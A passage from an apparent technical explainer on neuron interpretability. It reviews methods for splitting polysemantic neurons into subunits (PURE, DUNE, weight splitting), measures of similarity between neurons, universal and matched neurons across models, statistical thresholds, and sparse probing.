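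Another neuron showed one behaviour almost 50 times as often as a second. Someone reading the examples in order could easily have called the neuron monosemantic before reaching the rare ones, but the clustering put those in a separate group. However, Foote kept at most 100 examples per neuron, so only about two show the rare behaviour, one fewer than Bolukbasi and colleagues required for a pattern. A cluster this small is a good reason to look for more examples of the same kind, but it doesn't yet establish a second concept.

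To check whether the weights help, Foote repeated the clustering on the vectors that enter the MLP layer, without multiplying them by the neuron's weights. With the weights, the typical distance within clusters was 0.21 rather than 0.31, and the typical distance between clusters was 0.73 rather than 0.63. These distances don't show whether the clusters are right more often, and some tightness is guaranteed because Foote evaluated each clustering with the same distances used to create it. Foote also reports fewer sorting errors with the weights, but only as an impression.

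The distances can also serve as a training target. Foote trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on a small network with 64 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. An extra term in the training objective penalised a feature whenever its current contribution vector differed from its running average. The mean distance between a feature's examples fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and the share of features that never activated fell from 23.8% to 3.7%. However, the share of features active on a given input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, and the loss of accuracy from using the autoencoder's reconstruction rose from 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. The fall in distance is hard to interpret, since the extra term penalised almost exactly that quantity. Foote suggests that the features became broader, with each one responding to the same thing in a wider range of images.

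A further problem arises in transformers, where the upstream "units" of an MLP neuron are entries of the residual stream, which need not have meanings of their own. Rotating the stream's axes, as Gurnee and colleagues describe, should leave the model's behaviour unchanged but would change the contribution vectors. For example, if a neuron has weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give contribution vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the weights are (√2, 0) and the inputs are (1/√2, −1/√2) and (1/√2, 1/√2). The neuron's sum is still 1 for both inputs, but both contribution vectors are now (1, 0), so their similarity is 1.

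Foote's clusters therefore depend partly on the axes along which GPT-2 happens to store its residual stream. They may still make sense, because the vectors that enter the layer form clusters even without the weights, and rotating the axes doesn't change the cosine similarity between those vectors.

One way around this is to treat earlier neurons as the upstream units. An earlier neuron's direct contribution stays the same under any rotation of the stream, because the link between the two neurons is a dot product. A complete list of upstream units would also need to include everything else that writes to the stream, such as the attention layers, which move information between tokens.

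### Virtual neurons in image networks

In an image network such as ResNet-50, the units in the layer below usually have non-linear functions of their own, so there is more reason to treat them as meaningful. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, studied the penultimate layer of three ResNets. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured the contribution of upstream unit i to target neuron k as

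Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ,

where A is a unit's activation and the derivative is the rate at which the target neuron's activation changes with that of the upstream unit. For an active ReLU neuron that takes its input directly from unit i, the derivative is just the weight, so the list of R values is the contribution vector. The formula also works when the connection between the two units is more complicated.

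Dreyer and colleagues then applied k-means, a method that divides vectors into a preset number of clusters and represents each by its centre. They treated each centre as a "virtual neuron". To identify the concept in a new image, they computed the image's contribution vector and chose the nearest centre. One neuron split into virtual neurons for printed letters and orcas, and another into virtual neurons for lipstick and wild boar.

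Assigning an image to a single centre can hide a concept when two occur together. In the worked example, an image with both a dog and a violin might have the upstream activations (1, 2, 1, 0) and the contribution vector (2, 3, 1, 0). That vector is 3 away from the dog vector and 2 away from the violin vector, so the method would label the image "violin" and miss the dog. The two subunits would have the values 2.5 and 3.5, so both concepts would be detected.

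Fixing the number of clusters is another weakness. With k set to 2, k-means splits a monosemantic neuron in two and forces a neuron with three meanings into two groups. Dreyer and colleagues found examples of both. When they divided each neuron's images into two groups by their CLIP representations, the groups were especially well separated for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in a ResNet-50 layer. They take this as a sign that most of the layer's neurons are fairly monosemantic.

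To evaluate the clusters, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP to measure distances between the crops. They compared their method with an earlier one that clusters images by the activity of the target neuron's whole layer. Clusters based on upstream contributions were tighter and further apart than the earlier method's in all three networks and for every k from 2 to 5. On these measures, the upstream clusters came close to those made with DINOv2, an image model that compared the cropped images directly.

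The likely reason is that a layer's activity reflects everything in the picture. For one neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the images had similar contribution vectors, but the layer's activity varied much more because some of the images also contained aeroplanes or boats. A contribution vector leaves out most of that variation, since objects that don't affect the target neuron add little to the vector.

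This evaluation uses CLIP as a stand-in for human judgement, which Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their examples show that this substitution can mislead. Neuron 271 in ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. The opposite error also occurs. The contribution vectors of lacewing pictures were so alike that k-means put the lacewings in one cluster and everything else in the other, although CLIP grouped the pictures differently.

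### Splitting the weights

A virtual neuron is a label for a group of inputs, and the network still contains only the original neuron. So a researcher who wants to run feature visualisation on one concept, or switch off one concept and leave the other, needs a subunit with its own weights. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) builds such subunits for ResNet-50 using class labels. It works with channels, each of which is a neuron together with its copies at every position in the image.

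Hesse and colleagues first look for channels that matter to more than one class. A channel qualifies for a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to that class's score in over 75% of the class's training images. Such a channel may simply detect something the classes share, such as fur in dog breeds. They therefore average the contribution vectors over each class's images and call the channel polysemantic only if the averages for two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5. For channel 1660, which matters to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47. They chose the 0.5 threshold by hand after checking that almost all class pairs below it were far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

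Their split uses three new channels. The first keeps all the original weights except those that mainly serve the second concept, and the second keeps all except those that mainly serve the first. Both include the shared weights, so the network subtracts a third, "residual" channel that holds only those weights. In the dog and violin example, the first two channels would have the weights (2, 0, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5, 1, 0.5), and the residual channel (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The dog picture gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the violin picture gives 1 + 4 − 1 = 4, as before.

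Hesse and colleagues tested the split on images they had not used to build it. On images of the first class, the first new channel had on average 114% of the original channel's activation and the second had −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The residual channel was at about 0% for both classes. In an exact split, the sum of the two new channels' figures minus the residual's would be 100%, but it is 105% for the first class and 104% for the second. Hesse and colleagues do not comment on this difference. It might come from the original channel's constant, if the new channels leave that constant out.

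These numbers are good evidence that the split separates the two classes. They don't show that each new channel has one meaning, because the method was tested on the same classes it used to choose the weights. If the clock channel also responded to a third concept, the test would not reveal it. Feature visualisation gave a partial check. The clock channel's images looked more like clocks than the original channel's did, but still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two new channels share some weights.

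Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, a project that shares several researchers with Hesse's, remove the need for class labels. Their method has four steps:

1. For each unit, it collects the inputs that activate the unit most. In the main experiment these are 400,000 positions in ImageNet pictures, a far wider range of activation than the top 100 images.
2. It computes the contribution vector at each position and rescales it to length 1, so that only the proportions matter.
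3. It clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups, leaves scattered points out, and works out the number of groups itself. A weighted average represents each cluster.
4. It divides each incoming weight among the clusters. If an upstream unit is clearly more important to one cluster, or to a few, those clusters' subunits get the whole weight. Otherwise all subunits share it equally.

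A margin ρ between 0 and 1 determines what "clearly" means. An upstream unit's whole weight goes to one cluster's subunit if ρ times that cluster's entry for the unit is larger than every other cluster's entry. In the worked example, the rescaled entries for the third upstream unit are 0.45 for the dog and 0.32 for the violin. If ρ is 0.7 or less, the subunits share the third weight, as in the split above. If ρ is 0.75 or more, the whole weight goes to the dog subunit, and the subunits' values become 3 and 0 for the dog, and 1 and 3 for the violin.

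DUNE tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and picks the one that best separates the clusters. In the example, the two options tie because the right subunit exceeds the wrong one by an average of 2.5 in both. The choice seems to matter little in practice. When Bağcı and colleagues fixed one ρ for all units, the coherence of the subunits' top images barely changed for values from 0.05 to 0.95 and fell sharply only at 1.

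HDBSCAN's settings have a large effect on the number of subunits. For the same layer of the same model, DUNE produced an average of about 4, 8 or 11 subunits per unit, depending on how many positions it collected and how small a cluster it allowed. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted these settings so that DUNE would have about as many subunits as the sparse autoencoders in their comparison had features. The number of subunits is therefore not a count of the unit's concepts. The main experiment also required at least 1,000 positions per cluster, so a concept that accounted for fewer than 0.25% of the 400,000 positions could not get its own subunit.

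### Testing the subunits

Any additive split preserves the output, so the useful comparison is with a split that ignores the concepts. Bağcı and colleagues made one by dividing each unit's weights at random. They scored the subunits with several measures, and the table below shows two of them for DINOv2. C-Score is the average similarity among a subunit's 100 most activating images, measured in the model's own representations. SIM@1 is the correlation, times 100, between a subunit's activation on new images and the presence of the single concept that best describes the subunit.

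| Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Random split | 35.7 | 13.4 | unchanged |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |

The random split scored about the same as the original units, and DUNE scored much higher. This difference supports the assumption about upstream units better than the preserved accuracy does, because both splits preserve the output but assign the weights differently. But with a correlation of 0.34, the best single concept still leaves most of a subunit's activity unexplained.

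C-Score also has a weakness, because features drawn from the space in which it measures similarity can be expected to score highly. In one control, Bağcı and colleagues clustered the layer's own activity and used the cluster centres, which lie in that space, as features. These features had a C-Score of 80, well above DUNE's, but a SIM@1 of only 26.

For a third measure, three models that can read images each compared two grids of nine top images and chose the more coherent one. DUNE's subunits won 67% of their comparisons and the original units 43%, but an older factorisation method, which reconstructs the layer poorly, won 78%. The comparisons covered only the nine strongest examples, and the models stood in for people, as CLIP does in the work of Dreyer and colleagues. Neither team had people rate the results. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may not capture whether a unit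 represents a single concept.

The improvement held for several other image models, with one clear exception, the convolutional network ConvNeXtV2. Its subunits' top images became more alike (C-Score rose from 9.9 to 32.7), but a single concept predicted their activity no better than before (SIM@1 stayed at about 18). Three of the four sparse autoencoders reached a SIM@1 of 27 to 33 on that model.

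DUNE also produces similar subunits when rerun, with an average similarity of 92% between runs. But those runs used identical inputs, so they are only weak evidence that a different probing set would produce the same subunits.

### Language models

In a transformer, DUNE splits the entries of the MLP layer's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, and treats the MLP neurons as the upstream units. In the earlier notation for an MLP layer, DUNE divides a row of V, whereas Foote's contribution vectors use a row of W. Because these upstream units have their own non-linear functions, DUNE avoids the difficulty with Foote's method. The difficulty now affects the target, the entry being split, because an entry of the residual stream is only one of many possible axes. These entries can easily look polysemantic, and splitting them successfully doesn't show that the same procedure would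 work on MLP neurons.

Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, and obtained 26 to 28 subunits per unit on average. They used four tests:

- AutoInterp: a language model writes an explanation of a unit, and a judge uses it to tell which new passages activate the unit.
- Intruder: a judge has to find the one passage that doesn't belong with four passages that activate the unit. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.
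- Embedding: a separate text model has to tell activating passages from others by their similarity.
- Simulation: a model predicts the unit's activations from its explanation, as in the work of Bills and colleagues.

The results for layer 16 of Gemma were:

| Units | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
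| BatchTopK SAE | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |

DUNE has the best Simulation score of the methods tested on this layer, and it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But its Intruder score is barely above chance, which means the judge usually could not find a common theme in the passages that activated a subunit. This is largely because the standard test counts weak responses as activation, and DUNE's subunits are seldom exactly zero. When Bağcı and colleagues counted only passages that reached more than 75% of a subunit's maximum, the Intruder score rose to 38.3, compared with 42.6 for the BatchTopK autoencoder. With a threshold of 25%, DUNE had the highest AutoInterp score of any method, at 85.5. The subunits are thus fairly easy to interpret when strongly active, but a weak response shows little about which concept is present.

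DUNE did less well in layer 13 of Gemma and in Qwen, where it did not come first on any of the four tests. In Qwen, its Embedding score was slightly below that of the original units. Bağcı and colleagues do not report a random split for the language models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in Gemma comes from following the contribution patterns and how much from having more units.

The examples are easier to assess. Unit 139 in Gemma responds to web styling and to conversational prose, but its explanation, about software development and troubleshooting, fits only part of this. Its 24 subunits include one for Middle East politics, one for HTML and CSS code, and one for font styles in web design. The politics subunit is clearly a separate concept. The other two are similar enough that they may be facets of one concept, which again suggests that DUNE produces more subunits than there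 are concepts.

### Switching off a concept

The tests so far compare a subunit's activity with descriptions or examples. Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether suppressing subunits of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, could remove one object from a caption and leave the rest. For a picture of a cake, they asked the model whether there was a cake in the image and estimated how much each subunit contributed to the answer "yes". They then suppressed the subunits that contributed most and had the model describe the picture again.

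They did this for 2,955 combinations of an image and an object. A language model judged whether the new caption still mentioned the object, and a word search counted how many of the other objects were still there. More suppression removes the target more often but also damages the rest of the caption, so it is fairest to compare the methods at settings that remove the target about equally often:

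| Units suppressed | Captions without the target | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |

DUNE does the least damage at this level. In one case, suppressing the subunits for "pizza" changed the caption to a flatbread with the same toppings on the same wooden board. In another, the dog in the caption became a bird. This counts as a success in the test because the caption no longer mentions a dog.

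Bağcı and colleagues reached 54%, though, only by switching off subunits that accounted for 80% of the total push towards "yes". Switching off just the strongest subunits, which accounted for 20%, removed the target from only 11% of captions. A concept such as "cake" therefore seems to depend on many subunits. This fits with how DUNE splits each unit separately, so that several units can each end up with a subunit for the same concept.

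The steering test, like those on language models, doesn't compare its split of the weights with a random one. A random split would also give the researchers more and smaller parts to choose from, and that alone might make it easier to remove one object without disturbing the others.

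## Finding units that respond like the target neuron

Once a researcher has sorted the target neuron's inputs into groups, finding other units that respond to the same inputs can help identify what each group has in common. Suppose one group contains pictures of violins and suspension bridges. If another unit is active for both, and also for harps and tennis rackets, the group's concept may be taut strings or cables. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of candidate units, so researchers need a numerical measure of similarity to search them. They usually use the correlation between two units' activations over all inputs, but this works poorly for neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

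### Four measures of similarity

In the table below, a and b are two units' activations on the same inputs, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Each neuron has an incoming weight vector w and an outgoing weight vector v, and each input group has an average contribution vector c. A prime marks the other unit or group, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

| Measure | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of activations | Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² Σ(b − b̄)²) | Shared concepts that account for little of a unit's activity |
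| Cosine similarity of incoming weights | w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖) | The units' constants, and which inputs actually occur |
| Cosine similarity of outgoing weights | v·v′ / (‖v‖ ‖v′‖) | What activates each unit |
| Distance between input groups | 1 − c·c′ / (‖c‖ ‖c′‖) | Units that receive the same concept from different upstream units |

Correlation only requires that both units process the same inputs, so it works between layers and even between networks. For one target neuron, it takes little more computation than running the model on the probing set, because a program can keep a few running totals for each candidate. Comparing every neuron with every other takes much more computation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared the 98,304 neurons of one GPT-2 Medium model with those of another, which makes about 9.7 billion pairs. They kept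 a running sum for each pair instead of storing the activations, which they estimate would have taken 36 petabytes. At four bytes per number, however, the activations would take about 79 terabytes.

Comparing weights requires no data. For one neuron in GPT-2 Medium, it takes about 100 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second. But weights alone don't determine how a neuron behaves. Two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but if their two upstream units always have equal activations, the neurons respond identically. If two neurons have the same incoming weights but different constants, one may be active for every dog and the other only for the clearest pictures of dogs. Incoming weights also can't be compared directly between separately trained transformers, because the axes of their residual streams don't correspond.

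Comparing outgoing weights can identify neurons that have similar effects, whatever activates them. Strongly negative similarities are also worth looking for because they can indicate opposite effects. Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons in the last two layers of GPT-2 Medium whose outgoing weights had a cosine similarity of −0.886. Increasing the activation of one made the model's predictions less certain, while increasing the other's made them more certain.

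The distance between input groups compares one of the target neuron's concepts with one of another neuron's. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* uses it to link similar groups in different neurons. This takes a lot of work because it requires collecting and clustering examples for every candidate neuron, and GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons. The distance can also miss good matches. If one neuron detects dogs by their fur and another by their snouts, their contribution vectors may have nothing in common even though the same pictures activate both. Dividing the number of inputs that two groups share by the number that belong to at least one of them avoids this problem.

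### How extra concepts dilute a correlation

Suppose that units are simply on or off, that each concept occurs in a fraction p of inputs, and that no two concepts occur together. The target neuron carries k concepts, so it is on for a fraction kp of inputs. A unit that carries just one of those concepts is on for a fraction p. The correlation between them is

r = √((1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))),

which is close to 1/√k when concepts are rare. It falls faster if the other unit is also polysemantic. The table shows both cases for concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs:

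| Concepts in the target neuron | Correlation with a one-concept unit | Correlation with a neuron that has as many concepts and shares one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

If the concepts occur independently instead of never coinciding, these correlations are at most 0.03 higher.

A search for the neuron's closest neighbours is most likely to miss units for rare concepts. If the target neuron responds to one concept that occurs in 9% of inputs and another that occurs in 1%, a perfect detector of the common concept correlates with the neuron at 0.94, but a perfect detector of the rare one correlates at only 0.30. The list of closest neighbours may then contain many units for the common concept and none for the rare one.

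Two highly correlated neurons can also respond to different rare concepts. If both respond to a concept that occurs in 1% of inputs, and each also responds to a different concept that occurs in 0.01%, their correlation is still 0.99.

It is therefore better to run the search separately for each input group. The researcher removes the inputs in the neuron's other groups but keeps those that leave the neuron inactive. Without the inactive inputs, an on/off neuron would be on for every remaining input, and a constant has no correlation with anything. In the two-concept example, searching by group raises the correlation with the one-concept unit from 0.70 to 1, and with a two-concept neuron from 0.49 to 0.70. The second correlation is still below 1 because of that neuron's other concept, and removing this effect requires sorting that neuron's inputs into groups too.

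### Neuron families

Before searching every unit, a researcher can look at families of neurons that others have already described. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah et al., 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into groups such as edge detectors and texture detectors. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes groups in CLIP, including neurons for regions of the world and neurons for emotions.

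Families are a good source of candidates, but neurons in the same family can respond to different things. Two region neurons can respond to different regions, just as curve detectors respond to different orientations. If one of the target neuron's input groups seems to concern Japan, the region neurons are a good place to look, but we still have to check their activity on that group to see which of them, if any, matches. Goh and colleagues also found that some neurons in CLIP behave differently at medium and strong activations. A neuron may therefore belong to a family only when it is strongly active, which is another reason to compare groups of inputs rather than whole neurons.

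### Counterparts across training runs

A family that appears in only one network could be an accident of its training. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for neurons that reappear when the training starts from different random weights. They used five versions of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, and ran the same 100 million tokens through the models they compared. For each neuron in one model, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. They then repeated the search after replacing the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. A neuron's excess correlation is

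ϱ = average over the other models of (highest correlation with a neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture).

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if ϱ is above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, though three models were too few to establish this. A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth in the other model, so searching only layers near that depth could reduce computation.

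Universal neurons were inactive on most tokens and very active on a few, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred automated tests to find out what these neurons detected. Each test split the tokens by a property, such as whether they contained a digit, and measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activity the property explained.

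The most common type of universal neuron responded to a particular word or piece of a word, and was found mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded mainly to that letter and more weakly to tokens that began with it. Other universal neurons responded to the previous token (for example, if it contained a comma), to position in the text, to grammatical features such as negation, or to topics such as places in Canada.

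Late in the network, nearly all universal neurons raised or lowered the probability of particular sets of next tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050. The neurons that lowered the probability of a set were more active when the next token belonged to it, so their activity may resemble that of neurons that raise its probability, despite their opposite effect. Gurnee and colleagues also describe neurons that make an attention head attend to the first token of the text. The head copies little from that token, so these neurons effectively switch it off.

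Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in the same model. For example, 105 responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. These duplicates rarely had the same weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons may compute the same feature with independent errors, which later layers can average out. Alternatively, they may be polysemantic neurons that respond to the same common concept but to different rarer ones, as in the example with a correlation of 0.99. A researcher who finds a near-duplicate of the target neuron should look at the inputs to which the two respond differently, because these may reveal a second concept.

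*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small with 5 million tokens and followed the neurons through training. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, so having a counterpart is a fairly stable property. The paper also reports that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others barely changed them. That would be very surprising, because the others make up about 94% of the model's MLP neurons. The control probably switched off far fewer neurons, and without knowing how many, we can conclude little from the comparison about how important universal neurons are.

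### Matched neurons in larger models

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of matched neurons changes with model size. They used language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They paired models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and ran about 10 million tokens through each. The families split text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text that start and end at token boundaries in both models.

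They match two neurons, and call them Rosetta Neurons, if each is the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. They applied the same rule to image models of up to 5 billion parameters, matching neurons in networks that recognise images with neurons in networks that generate them. Each comparison took between 4 and 192 hours of GPU time, depending on model size.

The number of matches grew in proportion to xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. A tenfold increase in neurons therefore gives three to five times as many matches, while the share of neurons that match falls by between half and two thirds. The image model DINOv3 was an exception and showed no clear trend. Dravid and colleagues suspect this is because its training constrains the intermediate layers in an unusual way.

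Matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's outgoing weights affect a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all. This concentration increased with model size among matched neurons but stayed near zero among the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. The share of "yes" answers rose with size for matched neurons and fell for the others. These judgements have some value, since GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. But the top 20 images are too few to rule out that a neuron also responds to a second, rarer concept.

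In larger language models, more of the matched neurons' strongest activations came from code and mathematics. To test how specific a matched neuron can be, Dravid and colleagues used one from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed functions and wrong selections. An unmatched neuron whose top examples also looked like JavaScript scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The test compared only one neuron of each kind, but it shows how misleading top examples can be.

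To explain these trends, Dravid and colleagues model a network in superposition. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of feature r is proportional to r⁻ᵝ, with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is the variance it causes in its cleanest neuron divided by the variance from everything else. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ r⁻ᵝ log(1 + s), with a total Σ s of at most κN,

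where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner helps less and less. The best solution is

s = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The cutoff grows in proportion to N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match. As N increases, the top features become cleaner while a growing number of others remain mixed.

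Values of α between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4. Dravid and colleagues don't measure β separately, so these values don't test the model. The model's prediction that matched and unmatched neurons diverge is a better test, and their measurements support it.

The same model gives the correlation between two neurons that carry the same feature with scores s and s′:

r = 1 / √((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)).

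For a one-concept unit with no noise, 1/s′ is zero. A neuron with two equally strong concepts has s = 1 for each, which gives a correlation of 0.71, and a neuron with four has s = 1/3, which gives 0.50. These nearly match the values from the on/off calculation. Matching whole neurons by correlation thus favours neurons that one feature dominates, so matched neurons should look more monosemantic partly because of how the researchers selected them. It is less clear that selection could explain why the difference grows with size.

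A polysemantic neuron in a large model is therefore unlikely to have a counterpart that responds to all the same concepts. Its individual concepts may still have good neighbours, because larger models contain more selective neurons in total, even though these make up a smaller share of all neurons.

### Setting a threshold

The 0.5 threshold for universal neurons is a convention, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled value exists. The choice strongly affects how many neurons qualify. At the last checkpoint that Nandan and colleagues studied, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5, and 2.4% passed 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 on whole-neuron correlation also excludes a neighbour that perfectly tracks one of a neuron's four concepts, because its correlation with that neuron is 0.49.

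A better threshold comes from the similarity that unrelated units would reach in the same search. The number of candidates matters because the search returns only the best of them. If activations follow a bell curve, the best of 98,304 unrelated candidates will have a correlation of about 0.4 on 100 independent inputs, and about 0.14 on 1,000. Rarely active units can reach much higher correlations by chance. If the target neuron and every candidate are each active on exactly one of 100 inputs, about 980 unrelated candidates will match the target perfectly.

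A researcher can estimate the chance level for each input group by shuffling:

1. Take the inputs in the group, together with inputs on which the target neuron is inactive.
2. Shuffle the target neuron's activations among the inputs, so that they no longer line up with those of the candidates.
3. Record the highest correlation with any candidate.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times, and set the threshold at a value that only 1% or 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

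Shuffling whole passages of text is safer than shuffling single tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations, so 1,000 tokens from ten documents contain much less independent evidence than 1,000 tokens from 1,000 documents. Shuffling single tokens does not account for this, so the threshold ends up too low.

Passing a shuffled threshold shows only that two units are related in some way. Two neurons that are both more active in code than in prose would pass easily. The random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues used are a stricter comparison, because a mixture of a layer's neurons also reflects such broad patterns. A candidate that scores clearly higher than both the shuffled data and the mixtures has something specific in common with the target neuron.

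*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reports that two untrained networks already resemble each other somewhat, probably because their weights come from the same random distribution. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained models, and only about 20 to 100 between trained models when they shuffled the inputs. Their matching rule doesn't guarantee such low numbers. If all the correlations between two models with m neurons each were independent random numbers, m²/(2m − 1) pairs, or about m/2, would be mutual nearest neighbours. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so each mutual match should still pass a threshold before anyone uses it to interpret a neuron.

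Similarity between weights also needs a baseline. The closest of 98,304 random directions in GPT-2 Medium's 1,024-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a given neuron's weights. Real weights are not spread evenly over all directions, so random mixtures of the layer's own weight vectors give a more realistic baseline.

### When no unit is close

In every model Gurnee and colleagues tested, more than 95% of neurons had no close counterpart by their standard, so failing to find one is weak evidence against a proposed concept. The search may still have been too narrow, so the researcher can run it again for each input group with more examples, and include strongly negative correlations and units in nearby layers. Sparse autoencoder features, if available for the model, are also good candidates.

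If no single unit matches the target neuron's response to a concept, the concept may be spread over several units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared separately trained image networks and found near-perfect matches for some features. For others, no single neuron in the second network matched. The second network may still represent such a feature in a combination of neurons, which a search over individual units can't detect. The next step is to test whether several weakly similar units together predict when the target neuron's input group is present. Until such a test succeeds, the only evidence for the concept's label is the examples in the group and the upstream units that contribute to them.

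## Reading a concept from several units together

Several polysemantic neurons can identify a concept together even if none of them can do so alone. In the four-neuron layer described earlier, each of six features switches on a different pair of neurons, so when only one feature is present, the active pair identifies it. But if the features for pairs 1-2 and 3-4 are present together, all four neurons switch on, and the same happens with the features for 1-3 and 2-4, or for 1-4 and 2-3.

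The strength of the activations sometimes helps. Suppose features 1-2 and 1-3 occur together, each with strength 1, and their effects add up. The activations are then (2, 1, 1, 0). Neuron 4 is off, which rules out the three features that use it, and the other three neurons give three equations for the three remaining strengths, with only one solution. When all four neurons are on, there are six unknown strengths and still only four equations. If the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1), they fit any strengths a (zero or above) for which

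a₁₂ = a₃₄, a₁₃ = a₂₄, a₁₄ = a₂₃ and a₁₂ + a₁₃ + a₁₄ = 1.

Measuring the neurons more precisely would not narrow this down. The problem matters more when the features are common. If each of the six occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about 2.5% of the inputs that contain any of them contain two or more. That share rises to 24% when each feature occurs in 10% of inputs and to 66% at 30%. Reading neurons jointly is therefore reliable only if few of the features that share them are active at once.

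### Sparse probing

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which neurons carry a concept. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, search for them with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a network's activations whether some labelled property is present in the input. A k-sparse probe may use at most k neurons:

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ,

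where the a's are the neurons' activations and training sets the constant b and the weights w.

Choosing the neurons is much harder than fitting the weights, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 1.4 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues first discard neurons whose average activation is similar with and without the concept. For small k, they then use an optimisation method that can provably find the best group. For larger k, they train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat until k are left. They test the final probe on new data and report its F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most occurrences of the concept and raises few false alarms.

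The researchers applied this method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Compound words were the clearest example of a concept read from several neurons together. For each of 21 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other combinations. They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly on the probing data. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a great many unrelated phrases. One was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven", and in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe".

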